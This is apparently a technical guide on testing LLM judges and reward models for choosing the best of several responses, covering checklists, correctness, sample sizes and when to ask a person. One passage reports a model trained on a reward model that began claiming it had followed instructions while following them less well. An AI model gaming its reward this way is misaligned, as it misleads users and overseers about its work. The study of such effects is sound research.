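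The comparison favors checklists in one respect, because people had corrected them by hand. The shop would have to write its own or trust a model to do it, and no judge can catch a violation of a constraint that is missing from the list. But the comparison also puts checklists at a disadvantage, because the judge checked all the constraints in one call, and *RubricEval* found that separate calls work better.

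The checklist's advantage also depends on the kind of instruction. On single requests, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 both did slightly better without it (0.589 against 0.561 and 0.397 against 0.359, respectively). The checklist helped Gemini 3 Flash most in longer conversations, where its tau rose from 0.460 to 0.599. Apparently, a strong judge can find the constraints in a single request without help but overlooks some that a user stated several turns earlier.

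Much of the difficulty with system prompts comes from about 50 instructions in which the user contradicts the developer. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The labels follow the system prompt, but most judges preferred responses that followed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a tau of −0.474 on these instructions, far worse than guessing. Without them, its tau for instructions with system prompts would rise from 0.21 to about 0.38, close to its result on single requests.

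If a customer writes "just tell me which day it will come", reply B does what the customer asked, and a judge that favors the latest request will rank B above A. The judge may have taken the rule against new dates into account and still ranked it below that request. With a checklist, the shop can decide in advance which takes priority.

#### The prompt for overall judging

A prompt that works well for ranking systems may be a bad choice for ranking responses. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested the judging prompts from three well-known benchmarks on single pairs of responses with human labels. The benchmarks' developers had validated these prompts on system rankings. A simple prompt that asks directly for the better response and warns against some common biases did better on average. GPT-4o picked the right response in 85.7% of pairs with the simple prompt, compared with 81.1%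 to 83.0% with the benchmarks' prompts.

The average hides opposite results on different datasets. On MT-Bench, the benchmarks' prompts beat the simple one by 3 to 4 points. On the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, where the wrong response is the more attractive one, they did 6 to 14 points worse. A developer who compared the prompts only on general preferences would choose one that is worse at detecting whether a response follows the instruction.

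### Reasoning, voting and harder cases

Reasoning helped in all of Wen and colleagues' tests. When they turned it off, GLM-4.6's tau with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.285 to 0.253. In overall judging, each model lost only about 0.02.

Taking a majority vote over several runs helped GLM-4.6 more than Qwen3-32B. With five votes and a checklist, GLM-4.6 rose from 0.422 to 0.484, while Qwen3-32B rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. More than seven votes brought no further gain.

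Rankings became less accurate as the number of constraints rose, as the formula for false alarms predicts. They also became less accurate when stronger models wrote the responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that such responses are better and more alike, so the judge has fewer violations to find and each one has more effect on the ranking. A judge that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's.

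### Reward models

The best of the eight dedicated reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, reached a tau of 0.133, which corresponds to putting about 57% of pairs in the right order. Developers train such models on preferences between responses, and many of those preferences probably reflect polish. When one model writes all the responses and annotators remove the pairs that differ most in style, the remaining responses differ little in polish, so it is little help in ranking them.

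*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that adds one precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", to each of 160 prompts. The judge has to pick the one response out of four that meets the constraint, so guessing would score 25%. The same Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2, led the published results with 66.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 with 41.9%. *VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting judges, lists 39.7% for GPT-4.1 and 33.1% for GPT-4o.

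These weaknesses don't show in the benchmark's overall score, which averages six areas. Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5% overall and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3%. Newer judges do better on the constraint part, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4% in Wen and colleagues' tests. But a good result on that part may not carry over to longer instructions. Each of its prompts adds one constraint that a program can check, while IF-RewardBench has more than five constraints per instruction, including ones about style and persona.

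Reward models that reason before answering have not solved the problem either. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists scores from 9% to 37% for nine of them on the same 160 prompts.

An older benchmark, PPE, comes closer to best-of-n because it has 32 responses per prompt, all from one model. Its instruction-following part uses constraints that a program can check. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs in which only one response met the constraints. Every judge and reward model scored between 54% and 64%, and a rule based only on length scored 52%. Claude 3.5 was right on 58% of these pairs but on 86% of pairs of answers to mathematics problems. Counting words is easier than algebra, but Claude's prompt asked for the better answer in general, and a response that is ten words too long still reads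 well.

### Choosing the best of eight

A judge with a high tau can still choose the wrong response because the one pair it misorders may be the top two, as in the earlier example with four replies.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out how much this can cost. If a judge orders a share $A$ of the pairs correctly, with no ties, and chooses among $K$ responses, the average loss compared with perfect selection can be as large as

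$$(1-A)\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where labels run from 0 to 1. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and even for a judge that orders 27 of them correctly, the limit is 1. The whole scale can be lost when one response is perfect and the other seven are all nearly worthless. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 with eight responses, the judge would have to order 99.8% of pairs correctly.

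This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how well a judge's ordering of pairs predicts its choices in practice.

Wen and colleagues tested the connection on 300 new instructions from an online chat platform. For each instruction, one of their 16 models wrote eight responses, and annotators checked each response against every constraint. Fifteen judges then selected one of the eight responses. Twelve of the judges did this in two ways, once with a checklist and once by judging the responses overall. The table shows the average share of constraints that the selected responses met.

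| Judge | Best of eight, constraint by constraint | Best of eight, overall judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% |

The published results don't include scores for random or perfect selection, so recovery can't be calculated. Llama 3.1 8B had a tau of zero in overall judging on IF-RewardBench, so its 79.6% is probably close to what random choice would give. If so, the best judge improved on random choice by about six percentage points.

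Checklists lost their advantage in best-of-n selection. Eight of the 12 judges chose better responses with overall judging, including GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6, which had both ranked responses better with a checklist on IF-RewardBench. Ties are the likely reason. An instruction with five constraints allows only six different totals, and a judge that misses most violations will give several of the eight responses full marks. Tau-b adjusts for ties, so they barely lower a judge's result on the benchmark, but in best-of-n the choice among tied responses is left to chance. The fresh instructions may also have contained fewer conflicts between system prompts and users. With 300 instructions, gaps of less than a percentage point could easily be noise.

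Judges' overall performance on IF-RewardBench was nonetheless a good guide to which would select better responses. In 96 of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 judges, the judge with the higher tau also selected better responses, a rank correlation of 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.63 for LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 0.61 for the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and 0.58 for IFBench, a set of 444 pairs labeled by GPT-4o.

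IF-RewardBench had an advantage in this comparison because the same team ran the best-of-8 test with the same 16 models, annotation procedure and judging prompt.

### Judges built for the task

If ties are what cancels the benefit of checklists, it makes sense to add something that breaks them. Liu and Wang's judge, ReVeR, does this. A small model reads only the instruction and writes a list of hard rules, which every acceptable response must satisfy, and principles, which are matters of degree. A second small model gives each hard rule a score of 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100. If a response satisfies $m$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $\bar{p}$, its total is

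$$m + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so principles can only decide between responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules. Reply A would beat reply B by four rules to three however warm B is. But in the weighted sum discussed earlier, enough polish could make up for the rule B missed.

A wrong verdict on a hard rule also becomes more harmful, because no score on the principles can make up for a false alarm. ReVeR reduces such mistakes by running short programs to check word counts, forbidden terms and similar requirements. Liu and Wang found that it beat pairwise reward models twice its size on every instruction-following benchmark they used.

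They also found that accuracy on pairs doesn't always carry over to training. When they used the most accurate pairwise reward model to train another model, the trained model's responses began to include claims that it had followed the instructions. But it followed them less well than before training, as measured by IFEval, a benchmark that checks constraints with programs.

*IF-CRITIC* (2026), from the IF-RewardBench group, describes a judge trained to check lists of constraints. The judge beat o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro at evaluating instruction following.

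Checklists are less dependable when the items are broad qualities instead of constraints. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave newer judges lists of criteria for documents that averaged more than 9,000 tokens. For one set of research reports, the criteria raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at comparing pairs from 59% to 72% and GPT-5.2's from 47% to 71%. For the content of scientific surveys, they lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 78% to 61% and GPT-5.2's from 33% to 20%. A list helps when it contains what the expert raters cared about and the judge can check for those things. Otherwise it may distract the judge from what makes one document better than another.

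## When the judge cannot tell which answer is correct

A checklist can require a correct answer, but a judge can check for one only if it has the answer or can work it out. Suppose a customer asks the online shop whether a spare battery fits last year's camera. One reply is yes and the other is no, and both are short and polite. Nothing in either text shows which is right, so a judge without the shop's product list has to go by how plausible each reply sounds.

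Let $c$ be the share of such pairs on which the judge knows the answer or can work it out, and let $g$ be the share of the remaining pairs in which the more plausible response is also the correct one. The judge then picks the correct response with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,g$$

If $c$ is 0.4 and plausibility doesn't help the judge choose ($g$ = 0.5), the judge is right 70% of the time. If wrong answers tend to sound better and $g$ is 0.2, it is right 52% of the time.

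A judge's average ability to solve problems overstates $c$. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions with two responses each. On 80 easy questions both responses are correct, and on 20 hard ones only one is. A judge that can solve all the easy questions and four of the hard ones solves 84% of the dataset, but its $c$ is 0.2 because the choice matters only on the hard questions. If it guesses on the other 16, it picks the right response on 12 of the 20 hard questions, and its recovery is 20%.

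### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from questions like those 20. They started with college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests, all with answers that a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one for the rest. Of the resulting 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

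Filtering by difficulty is appropriate here, although it often makes a benchmark unrepresentative. Best-of-n can affect whether the user gets a correct answer only when some drafts are right and others are wrong.

In one pair, both responses calculate how many bits a noisy channel can carry when the total output power, including noise, is limited. The correct response subtracts the noise before applying the standard formula and gets ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The other doesn't subtract it and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2), about 0.79 bits. Both derivations are tidy and use the same formula, so someone who doesn't know information theory may not be able to tell which is correct.

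Votes from the general public are a poor guide to pairs in which the correct answer is hard to identify. Tan and colleagues argue that annotators under time pressure can't check a difficult proof or program, and may choose the longer or more plausible response instead. A developer who validates a judge against those votes scores it higher for making the same mistakes.

In the original tests, which are now dated, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. This result looks worse than it is for two reasons. GPT-4o wrote the responses, so the questions are hard for GPT-4o specifically. The scoring is also strict, because the judge sees each pair in both orders and changing its verdict counts as a mistake. A judge that guessed separately for each order would be right on only 25% of pairs, while one that guessed once and kept the same answer would be right on 50%.

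The benchmark is based on the premise that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This is plausible, but it depends on the question. Checking a solution to an equation by substituting it is easier than finding it, but an answer to a law exam question can't be checked that way. If the premise holds, today's models should do much better on these 350 pairs, since they are much better at mathematics and programming. But anyone can repeat the procedure with questions that the newest model gets right only some of the time, and the new pairs should be hard for that model.

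### Judging mathematical answers

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how models' ability to solve problems relates to their ability to judge answers. It used eight open models, which both wrote the answers and judged them. A judge saw two answers to a mathematics problem and had to decide whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. The problems came from three datasets, including GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems).

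The four largest judges were more than 95% accurate when both answers were correct, and had the most trouble when both were wrong. But two correct answers always match, so a judge can do well on them just by accepting any answer that two models agree on. When the two answers matched, Llama 3.1 70B was 95% accurate on the school problems but only 79% accurate on the competition problems, presumably because models agree on wrong answers more often when the problems are hard.

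For best-of-n, the pairs that matter are those with exactly one correct answer.

| Judge | School problems, all pairs | School problems, one correct | Competition problems, all pairs | Competition problems, one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 78% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89% | 77% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82% | 52% | 55% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 59% | 51% | 61% |

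A developer who compared the last two judges on all pairs would choose Gemma on both datasets. But Llama 3.1 8B was better on both at picking out the correct answer when there was only one. (Some of the mistakes on these pairs were probably verdicts that both answers were correct or both wrong. In best-of-n those would lead to a coin toss, so the judges would choose correctly somewhat more often than the table suggests.)

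The judges' choices also seemed to depend more on which of the two models was stronger than on which answer was correct. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model had the correct answer, but was often below 20% when the weaker model had it. The difference in ability between the two models explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy on these pairs.

Favoring the stronger model is a reasonable strategy for a judge that can't solve the problem. Suppose model X gets 90% of problems right, model Y gets 50%, and their mistakes are independent. Only X is right on 45% of problems and only Y on 5%, so a judge that always picks X is right on 90% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. It would also rank the two models correctly. But a developer would do just as well by using X for every problem. When one model writes all the answers, the judge can't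 use this strategy at all. Stephan and colleagues found that their judges consistently identified the better model but couldn't reliably raise the share of problems answered correctly.

They suspect that stronger models have a more convincing style. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features such as sequences of parts of speech, and they conclude that judges largely ignore the reasoning. That conclusion goes a little too far, because style is a clue to which model wrote an answer, and therefore to how likely the answer is to be right. Even the verdicts of a judge that checked every step would be partly predictable from style.

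### Giving the judge an answer to compare

With a reference answer, the judge compares two results instead of solving the problem. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on VerifyBench, where the judge decides whether the final result is correct in each of 316 model answers averaging about 3,000 tokens.

| Judge | Answer only | With criteria | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 41% | 80% |
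| Qwen3-Max | 53% | 54% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 56% | 89% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 69% | 82% |

GPT-5.2 led GPT-4o-mini by 31 percentage points without a reference and by less than three with one. The formula at the start of this section predicts this if the judges differ mainly in $c$, since a reference supplies the knowledge that the weaker judge lacks. Criteria don't supply that knowledge, and they made almost no difference or did slight harm. VerifyBench tests verdicts on single answers, so the table doesn't directly measure selection, but a judge that recognizes a wrong answer can also reject it in favor of a right one.

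References are much less useful for long documents, which can be good in many different ways. On scientific surveys, references raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at judging structure from 71% to 80% but lowered its accuracy at judging content from 78% to 74%. GPT-5.2 got worse at both, falling from 42% to 31% on structure and from 33% to 23% on content. A judge given one expert's survey as a reference may mark down another survey just because it covers the topic differently.

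Reference answers suit benchmarks, where someone already knows what is correct. When the shop is choosing which reply to send, it usually has no correct reply on file, and if it had one, it could send that without using a judge. It can still give the judge the facts that a correct reply depends on, such as the list of cameras that the battery fits.

#### Solving first

A judge with no reference answer can write its own before it reads the candidates. Stephan and colleagues recommend dropping the verdict and instead taking a majority vote among the two candidates' answers and the judge model's own. When the candidates disagree, the judge's answer decides the vote if it matches one of theirs.

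This removes the influence of a persuasive wrong answer, but it can't increase $c$. The vote picks the wrong answer when the judge makes the same mistake as one of the candidates, which is most likely when the same model wrote them all. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It doesn't work for replies to a complaint, because two replies will almost never match exactly.

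#### Running the code

When the responses are programs, tests can often show which one works without relying on the judge's opinion. JudgeBench labels its coding pairs with an automatic checker. In the database example from Kwok and colleagues, running both queries on the real database would have exposed the flaw that Gemini described as minor. But if both programs pass, the judge still has to read the code and decide which is more likely to fail on an untested case.

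### Research proposals

Some choices have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts describing a research need. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

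Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched another's only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of the pairs.

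The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, and the average was 52%.

With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The evidence is weaker still because Fable 5 was picked out as the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average and the lowest about 40%, which almost exactly matches the observed scores. This is only a rough comparison, because real models don't guess independently and the pairs share proposals. One sign that Fable 5 does better than guessing is that its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

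Newer models did no better. The nine released after Fable 5, between mid-June and late July 2026, scored from 46% to 59%. The most recent, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%. Four of the nine scored below 50%, but a model that guesses would do so about half the time. On 92 pairs, only a score under about 40% would suggest that a model was doing worse than guessing.

The human figure is uncertain too. It comes from 85 of the pairs, so its margin of error is about nine points. For most pairs, it also combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with a score for the second that may come from someone else. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. People are probably better than Fable 5 at this task, but their lead could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The task also tests how well they predict the judgments of a few particular people, since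 one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web.

#### Proposals for the same prompt

Only 18 of the 92 pairs contain two proposals for the same prompt, as within-input selection requires. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74, which leaves about four correct choices among the 18. A model that guessed at random would score that low less than 2% of the time.

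Baig and colleagues trace this weakness to the prompt. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. But the prompt seemed to drive the models' choices 42% of the time on same-prompt pairs, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Part of the failure therefore comes from applying the wrong standard, which a developer can correct without a more knowledgeable judge.

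#### Finding out by experiment

In the recorded discussions, 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment can settle these disagreements when more discussion can't. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by experimental results instead of expert opinion. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. *TasteVal* measured how much compute the model needed to match a human expert's score.

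Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike the models in TASTE, it could test an idea, see it fail and try another. The tasks also fixed the research problem in advance, so we can't tell from the result whether Opus 5.5 could have picked the better of two proposals before anyone ran an experiment.

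## How to test a judge on the choice it will make

How well a judge chooses depends on the task, the model that wrote the responses and how much the responses differ. Published results rarely match a developer's own case on all three, so the developer has to test the judge on the kind of choice it will make.

### Inputs, responses and labels

The first step is to write down the decision the judge will make, because it determines what the test must contain. The online shop's judge might have to pick the best of four replies to a customer, all written by one model, excluding any reply that breaks a rule. If the shop only wanted to know which of two models writes better replies on average, it would need a system ranking, which requires a different test.

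The next step is to take a random sample of real inputs and have the generator write four responses to each, with the same settings it will have in use. Responses from other models, or deliberately bad ones, usually make the choice easier. Even a different setting of the same generator can change the result, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found with exam and reasoning questions in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They measured how often a judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question. The judge did worse than chance on questions the generator almost never got right, and improved steeply as correct answers became more common. The pattern persisted when every set contained exactly two correct answers and six wrong ones, so having more correct answers to find doesn't fully explain the improvement.

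They then kept the judge and switched to another generator, Mimo v2.5, with its reasoning on or off. The judge averaged 0.849 in both cases. With the generator's reasoning on, the judge's success again depended heavily on how rare correct answers were, but it hardly did with reasoning off. A developer who tested one setting and deployed the other would predict the judge's average correctly but be wrong about which questions it fails on.

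At least two people should then compare the responses independently, following the shop's rules and without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students but haven't yet done it. They would keep a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with one another.

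Noise in the labels limits how high any judge can score, and labels from a second person let us estimate that limit. If each person picks the majority's favorite with probability $v$, two people agree with probability $v^2 + (1-v)^2$. If they agree on 70% of pairs, $v$ is about 0.82, so even an ideal judge would match one person's label only about 82% of the time. People often disagree even on fairly concrete questions. Wen and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.67 when they first checked whether responses met the given constraints.

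A third person can settle the disputed pairs. Dropping them makes the test easier than the real task, because the judge will have to choose between such replies when it is used. Results are worth reporting both with and without the disputed pairs.

### Running the judge

The developer should test the judge exactly as it will be used, with the same model version, prompt, scale, number of repetitions and tie-breaking rule. If the judge compares pairs, the developer should run each pair in both orders and combine the two verdicts as the final system will.

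*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises making all adjustments to the prompt before the test and on different inputs. A developer who rewords the prompt until the judge does well on the labeled inputs will overestimate the judge. If the test results lead to a change, the new version has to be tested on new inputs.

The format matters because changing it can improve one measure and worsen another. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the reference verdicts less often in all four settings. But they produced fewer ties between responses to the same input, and models trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. Choosing a format only by the accuracy of single verdicts would have favored true-or-false verdicts, which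 were usually less useful for training.

The results should describe choices within each input. Chen and colleagues, for example, calculate most of their measures separately for each query and then average them. The shop should report within-input correlation, the tie rate (especially for first place), top-1 accuracy, recovery, agreement between people, the share of violations caught, and the false-alarm rate.

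Together, these numbers help locate the problem. If the judge is usually right when it scores two responses differently but ties on most pairs, finer scores or token probabilities may be enough to fix the problem. They won't help if the judge seldom ties and still chooses badly. Low top-1 accuracy is fairly harmless if recovery is high.

It also helps to split the results by the size of the quality gap, measured for instance by how many constraints separate the two responses. In Landesberg's pairwise test, accuracy was 66.3% on the smallest gaps and 94.1% on the largest. With equal numbers of both kinds, such a judge would be right on 80% of pairs. If nine in ten had small gaps, it would be right on 69%. A developer can use the split to estimate the judge's accuracy when a better generator writes drafts that are closer in quality. The split also shows how serious the mistakes are, because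 picking the worse response loses little quality when the gap is small.

### Comparing with no judge at all

Recovery compares the judge with random choice, but the shop has other ways of managing without a judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, took this into account in JETTS, a benchmark of selection in mathematics, code and instruction following. One model wrote ten responses to each input, nine of them with random variation. For the tenth it used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. A developer without a judge could simply use that response, so JETTS measures the gain over it:

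$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here $p$ is the average performance of the responses each method selects. The formula is the same as for recovery, with the greedy response in place of a random one. The table's last column converts the averages to recovery, but only approximately, because the averages cover many datasets and generators.

| Selection method | Gain over greedy response | Approximate recovery |
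|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

OffsetBias beats random choice, but a developer would do slightly better by generating one greedy response without a judge. The results for the two Skywork judges also show why the source of the responses matters. On RewardBench, which pairs responses from different models, the smaller judge was only about four percentage points less accurate than the larger one. In JETTS, where all ten responses came from one model, the smaller judge's gain was less than a quarter of the larger one's.

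None of the judges reliably improved code. On two sets of mathematics problems, few of them beat a majority vote among the ten answers, and those that did mostly helped weak generators. These judges are now old and have at most 70 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparisons are still worth copying.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) gives a newer but very small example. A judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions and picked an exactly matching answer 3 times. Always taking the first answer would have found a match 4 times, and a majority vote would have found one 6 times. Those differences could easily be chance, but a developer would want to know about them before paying for a judge.

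A judge can also supplement a majority vote. On stored sets of answers, Ji and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.8% with majority voting alone to about 71% by combining how often each answer appeared with the judge's ranking. Most of the improvement came from questions where a wrong answer appeared more often than the correct one.

#### Using published benchmarks to make a shortlist

Benchmarks can reduce the number of judges to test. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average results in best-of-n selection on other tasks. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests whether responses follow constraints, so RewardBench 2 is less useful for a team that mainly worries about broken constraints.

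Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, test judges of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. An LLM inserted one error into a copy of an agent's work, such as a claim that its source doesn't support, and left the rest alone. Two annotators checked each pair, with a kappa of 0.86. When judges scored the two versions separately, the best results were 46% for errors in reasoning, 55% for misuse of tools and 48% for flaws in the final report. (Equal scores counted as failures, so these figures don't mean that the judges usually preferred the flawed version.)

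Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven flawed versions. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to outscore every flawed version instead of just one. The drop was larger for records of the agent's steps than for final reports. Pairwise accuracy therefore overestimates best-of-n accuracy even when the pairs are realistic.

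### How many inputs to label

If a judge's true accuracy on pairs is about 60%, the number of independent pairs needed for a 95% margin of error of five percentage points is

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

An interval from 55% to 65% shows that the judge beats a coin toss, but does not distinguish it from a judge that is right 63% of the time. If the developer splits the pairs into three equal groups by quality gap, the margin of error for each group is about nine points.

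Several pairs from one input count for less than the same number from different inputs. If the judge misunderstands the customer's request, it may get all six pairs wrong for the same reason. If it overrates one reply, that affects all three pairs containing the reply. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard approximation for how much such clustering increases the variance of an average:

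$$1 + \rho(B-1)$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs per input, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correct and incorrect verdicts that lies between inputs. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and the shop labels all six pairs for each of 62 inputs, the factor is 2. The 372 pairs then give the same precision as about 186 independent ones, and the margin is seven points instead of five. The shop needs about 123 inputs, or 740 pairs, to bring the margin back to five points.

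*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for clustering. Landesberg instead uses a bootstrap, which also works for recovery. A program draws inputs at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

If employees' time is the main limit, one pair from each of 370 inputs gives the most precise accuracy figure. But top-1 accuracy and recovery need labels for all four replies, and recovery also needs a fairly large sample. When Landesberg estimated recovery from about 500 labeled inputs instead of 5,000, the interval ran from 17.3% to 29.1%.

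People should label a random sample of inputs, not the ones that look interesting. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study can be more efficient if it assigns more human ratings to the kinds of item on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. For example, the shop could sample complaints more heavily than questions about opening hours. It would then have to weight each kind by its share of real messages.

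### What recovery to expect

A developer who knows only the within-input correlation can use it to estimate recovery roughly. For best-of-four, Landesberg estimates that 25% recovery needs a correlation of about 0.17, 50% needs about 0.42, and 75% needs about 0.76. Landesberg suggests that selection starts to be useful in practice at around 0.4.

The next table compares the thresholds with results from the same paper. Its third column fills in the values between thresholds with straight lines.

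| Test | Within-input correlation | Recovery implied by thresholds | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.27 | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, labels from GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 37% | 2% |
| Mathematics, four answers | 0.30 | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 500 inputs | 0.47 | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, labels from GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 59% | 52% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.63 | 65% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, 500 inputs | 0.70 | 71% | 69% |

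The thresholds are too optimistic for most of these tests and far too pessimistic for RewardBench 2. Recovery also depends on ties and on the spread of quality, since one excellent response among three poor ones is easier to find than the best of four similar ones. A correlation below 0.2 is a reason to look for another judge, but a higher one can't replace measuring recovery directly.

Landesberg's small trial with one generator, mentioned earlier, shows how much the results of a single test can differ by measure. The pooled correlation of 0.70 would reassure many developers, but recovery was only 2.2%. The judge tied on 69.4% of pairs, and its top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from random choice.

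But if recovery varies between inputs as much as it did in the main test, the margin of error with 24 prompts is about 32 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as the 29% that the idealized case predicts. Also, the trial measured agreement with GPT-5.2, not with people.

### When to ask a person

A judge that isn't good enough to make every choice may still make most of them, if the shop can tell which ones to pass to an employee. The obvious way to tell is by the margin between the two highest scores. Landesberg tested this in a simulation on 500 prompts, replacing the judge's pick on a quarter of them with the response that had the best reference label.

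| How the quarter was chosen | Average label of selected responses | Share of possible gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest score margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated confidence interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect knowledge of where help matters most | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin was nearly useless because it was zero on 99% of these prompts. Finer scores might not fix this, because the value of asking depends on two things:

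$$\text{expected gain} = P(\text{judge is wrong}) \times \text{average loss when it is wrong}$$

In Landesberg's full dataset, the judge was right slightly more often when the margin was large, but its mistakes there tended to be worse. The two effects roughly canceled out.

For the confidence interval, the judge gave a range along with each score. Prompts with wider ranges had slightly more mistakes, and those mistakes were considerably more serious, so both raised the expected gain. The fifth of prompts with the widest ranges had 3.6 times the expected gain of the fifth with the narrowest. The ranges were useful even though they were inaccurate. The judge called them 95% intervals, but only 74% contained the reference label.

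Scoring each response five times and measuring the spread worked about as well but took more computation. Both signals had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain. But the correlation for stated intervals was only 0.13 on mathematics problems and 0.10 in a separate run on 300 prompts, so a developer should check the signal on the labeled test inputs before relying on it. The simulation assumes that whoever takes over always finds the best response. Real employees would sometimes choose wrongly, so the gain would be smaller.

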